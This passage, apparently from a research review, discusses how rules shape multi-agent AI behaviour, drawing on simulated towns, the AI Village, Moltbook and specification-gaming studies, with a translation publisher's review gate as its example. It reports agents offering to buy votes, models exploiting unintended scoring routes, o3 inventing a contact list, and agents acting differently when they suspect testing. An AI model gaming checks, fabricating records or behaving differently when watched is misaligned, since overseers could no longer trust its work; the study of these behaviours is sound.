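It's also easy to mistake what agents say for what they do. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but *Emergence World* confirmed only two such trades across all five towns. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's corruption rates depend on a judge that read transcripts, and most of their experimental conditions had only ten runs. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) and *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) both argue that believable conversations don't show that a simulated group behaves realistically as a whole.

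Most of the experiments were also short. The simulated towns ran for fifteen days at most, and many of the games lasted a few dozen rounds or fewer. Most of the experiments used models that were small or out of date by late 2026.

### How a rule's effect changes once agents learn it

The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, describes a related problem in economics. People choose their behaviour partly in response to the rules, so a pattern that held under the old rules may disappear under new ones.

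Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explains this with American football, where a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. In his example, the Houston Oilers nearly always kick the ball away on the fourth down when they are in their own half, so anyone could predict that they will do the same next week. But if the league allowed six downs, nobody who understood the game would expect them to keep kicking on the fourth.

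Something similar could happen to the publisher's review gate. Suppose contractors do careless work on 30 of every 100 ten-page translations, and a reviewer who looks at a careless page notices the problem 90% of the time. The publisher tests two rules, each of which checks one page per translation. Later, the contractors learn the rule and do one page properly:

| Rule | Careless translations accepted in the test | Accepted after contractors adapt |
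|---|---|---|
| Check the first page | 3 | 30 |
| Check a random page | 3 | About 6 |

The two rules give the same results in the test. But once contractors know about the first rule, they can do the first page properly and neglect the rest. Under the second rule, the reviewer still checks a careless page 90% of the time, and so catches 81% of the careless translations. The first rule could do more harm in practice than the table shows, because contractors who used to be careful might become careless too.

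*ADAGE* (2025) applies the critique to simulations whose agents follow fixed rules, and proposes letting the agents and their environment adapt to each other. Language-model agents can adapt without special programming, but only if they have enough time and information. In Yujiao Chen's threshold game, hiding the loser's name protected the poorest agent much less when the game had three rounds instead of one.

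### Whether capable agents help or hurt

A more capable agent may better understand what a rule is for and follow it through a longer task. It may also be better at finding cases the rule doesn't cover.

Some evidence for the optimistic view comes from the AI Village, a project by the research group AI Digest. Its agents run on different models, and each has a computer with internet access. They share a group chat and work towards open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, while the later GPT-5.2 had not done so. The Village runs only one copy of each model, so part of the difference could come from what happened to that copy. Teo's punishment experiment also supports the optimistic view, because the largest model mostly punished the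 right agents and some smaller ones didn't.

The evidence for the pessimistic view is more systematic. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight kinds of task in which a model could score highly by doing something the designers hadn't intended. Every model tested did this at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight. Training models to reason by rewarding successful results raised the rate substantially, while letting them reason for longer raised it only a little. Safeguards added when the model was in use reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

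The problem therefore seems to come more from how developers train capable models than from how much the models think. It also varies between companies, with the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. An upgraded model may or may not exploit a publisher's rules more than the old one did, so the publisher should check.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that greater capability can make matters worse even when every agent does what its owner wants. In a hypothetical example, booking agents reserve more restaurant tables than their users need, and restaurants respond by overbooking. The result is empty tables and people who can't get a meal. The better an agent exploits a pattern in how others behave, the more reason those others have to change their behavior. The argument is theoretical, but it fits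 the review example, where a contractor that understood the first-page check better would defeat it sooner.

More capable models probably help most when rules coordinate agents that want the same result, and are more of a risk when a rule rewards something that only approximates what the publisher wants.

### Guides that nobody reads

The AI Village is useful for finding problems that a designed experiment might leave out. Tekofsky describes its events as "existence proofs", meaning they show what can happen but not how often or why. The Village had grown from four agents to 27 by the time Kozobarich, an outside observer, wrote about it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

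The agents wrote a lot of guidance but made little use of it. They produced onboarding guides but didn't direct newcomers to them, and they recorded lessons that they later had to relearn. Giving them a way to search the Village's history didn't solve this. Agents may never apply the publisher's rules if no step of their work requires opening the document that contains the rules.

Shared records can work well when the next job depends on them. Google Cloud describes a project in which an editor agent crashed during final assembly, and the lead agent read its plan and finished the work. This is a company's account of its own system, but it suggests that the record was used because the lead agent needed it to finish the job, whereas the Village agents could carry on without reading their guides.

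Records can also preserve mistakes. Village agents regularly condense their memories, and Kozobarich found that they often kept a conclusion but lost the doubts about it. In one case, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and the group lost more than eight hours because the other agents believed it existed. In another, humans told the agents that a document they were looking for didn't exist. The agents treated this as an attempt to deny their experience, and one of them later recorded it that way in a history of the Village.

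Village agents also had trouble telling when a task was done. When asked for ways to use human helpers, they expanded a scavenger hunt within five minutes into a worldwide project with buried time capsules and environmental sensors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem and once stopped 80 minutes early after promising to make progress. The organisers eventually added automatic reminders for idle agents. The publisher can tell more easily when work is done, because it can define an order as finished once a reviewer has approved it and the payer has paid.

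Tekofsky also notes that agents in late 2025 more often assumed they were in training or a test, even though the Village gave them access to the real internet. This makes simulations harder to interpret. An agent in a simulation might behave well because it expects someone to grade it, or carelessly because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

### Rule changes on a live platform

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers evidence on a much larger scale. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from its first 40 days. Agents on the platform regularly download a file of instructions and follow it as a checklist. The researchers found archived copies of the platform's instruction files and compared behaviour before and after six changes. These are four of them:

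| Date in 2026 | Change | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 8 | New agents may make 3 posts and 20 comments, and create 1 community, on their first day | First-day actions per new agent | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| February 25 | Agents must solve a puzzle before a post becomes public; looser rules on following others | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
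| About March 1 | New checklist that tells agents not to post just because time has passed | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance doesn't, but their figures don't show this very clearly. If they are right, that would support executable rules over charter prompts.

The cryptocurrency ban was only a written rule. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%, but their share of the main community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. This implies that other posts there fell by about 79%, so the ban probably didn't cause most of the drop.

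The limit on new agents has a similar problem, because a limit of 20 comments can't explain how far their activity fell. Excluding posts, newcomers' average number of first-day actions fell from about 29 to 0.4. Commenting had fallen across the whole platform, from 2.2 million comments on the busiest day in early February to under 10,000 a day by February 11–12. Newcomers still averaged 3.57 posts, above the limit of three, so the limit apparently didn't stop all of them.

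After the February 25 change, which combined two rules, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The puzzles may still have helped, because verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. If unverified posts stayed hidden, readers saw little of the surge.

In the March result, posts halved after the written instructions changed, which doesn't fit a simple contrast between hard and soft rules. Where the text appears may matter, as in the AI Village. But the new checklist also included an instruction to upvote comments that agents enjoyed, and the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

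None of these comparisons has a control group, and other events happened during the periods compared. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), the platform had a security breach on January 31 and restarted on February 3. One of the other two rule changes, a limit on comments, also began on January 31.

### Moderation and roles on Moltbook

Studies of Moltbook seem to disagree about whether its agents enforce norms. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm. *MoltNet* (2026) found complaints in half of 60 communities that discussed automated token-minting posts without being overrun by them. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments had a downvote. The ten accounts with the most harmful content had 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

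These findings are compatible if agents object to bad behaviour but rarely punish it. Complaints can express a norm, but there is little sign that agents back them with sanctions. *MoltGraph* (2026) found that a fairly small number of agents held many of the moderator roles, although none had a monopoly. This doesn't show whether they used those roles well.

Profiles didn't work as roles either, since about 98% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own description. So a publisher can't count on the label "legal reviewer" to keep an agent to legal work without matching instructions or permissions.

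*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of thirteen agents deployed on the same platform for a week. One agent had default settings, and the other twelve were split into three groups of four. The first group varied the personality file, the second the model and the third the operating rules. Average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words across the personalities, from 96 to 216 across the models and from 66 to 93 across the rules.

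Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality instructions have the most influence. But they wrote one personality to speak rarely and another to explain things, so the wide range isn't surprising. Each setting had only one agent, and they didn't cross the rules with the models. They measured style and the range of communities each agent joined, not stability. Two of the agents had to check every action for accuracy and safety before posting, but the study doesn't report whether their posts were more accurate or safer.

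### A test that would carry more weight

A better experiment could test six models under four sets of rules, in every combination, on work like the publisher's. The models should include the strongest available and come from several companies. Some groups should mix models, since the Grok agents in the mixed town broke far fewer laws than those in the all-Grok town. Each set of rules should also have a sham version of the kind Han used, to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of extra computation.

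Software should score the main results. The researchers could plant known errors in some documents and have it count how many of those errors reach the client, how many payments break the rules and how many orders arrive on time. To measure writing quality as well, they could have people rate a sample without knowing which group produced it.

Trivedi and colleagues point out that many current tests use scripted opponents, and recommend opponents that adapt strategically. In this test, the contractors' agents could earn more by getting bad work accepted, and could keep what they learn from month to month. Runs should last at least three months so that the researchers can compare a rule's effects in the first and last months. They should also introduce shocks at random times, such as a forged invoice, a missing contractor or a sudden change of model, and measure how long each group takes to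 recover.

This would take many runs. Suppose a gate cuts the share of failed runs from 30% to 10% with one model but leaves it at 30% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first model's improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about 60 runs with the gate and 60 without. To have the same chance of showing that the gate's effect differs between the two models, they need about 140 runs of each model with the gate and 140 without. At 140 runs each, all 24 combinations would take 3,360 runs. A thousand orders within one run can't replace separate runs, because they share the same history.

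The researchers could use shorter runs to narrow down the rules, as long as they then put the remaining rules through the full test. More runs with the same models wouldn't show that a rule works with a new model. To check that, they could choose the best rule, publish a prediction about it and test it on a model released afterwards.

Live platforms could also run randomised experiments. Almost 69,000 agents joined Moltbook in the week after it announced the newcomer limits. Applying the limits to a random half of these agents would have separated the effect of the limits from the general collapse in comments. Since agents affect one another, randomising whole communities might be better, though agents that post in several communities would still make the comparison less accurate.
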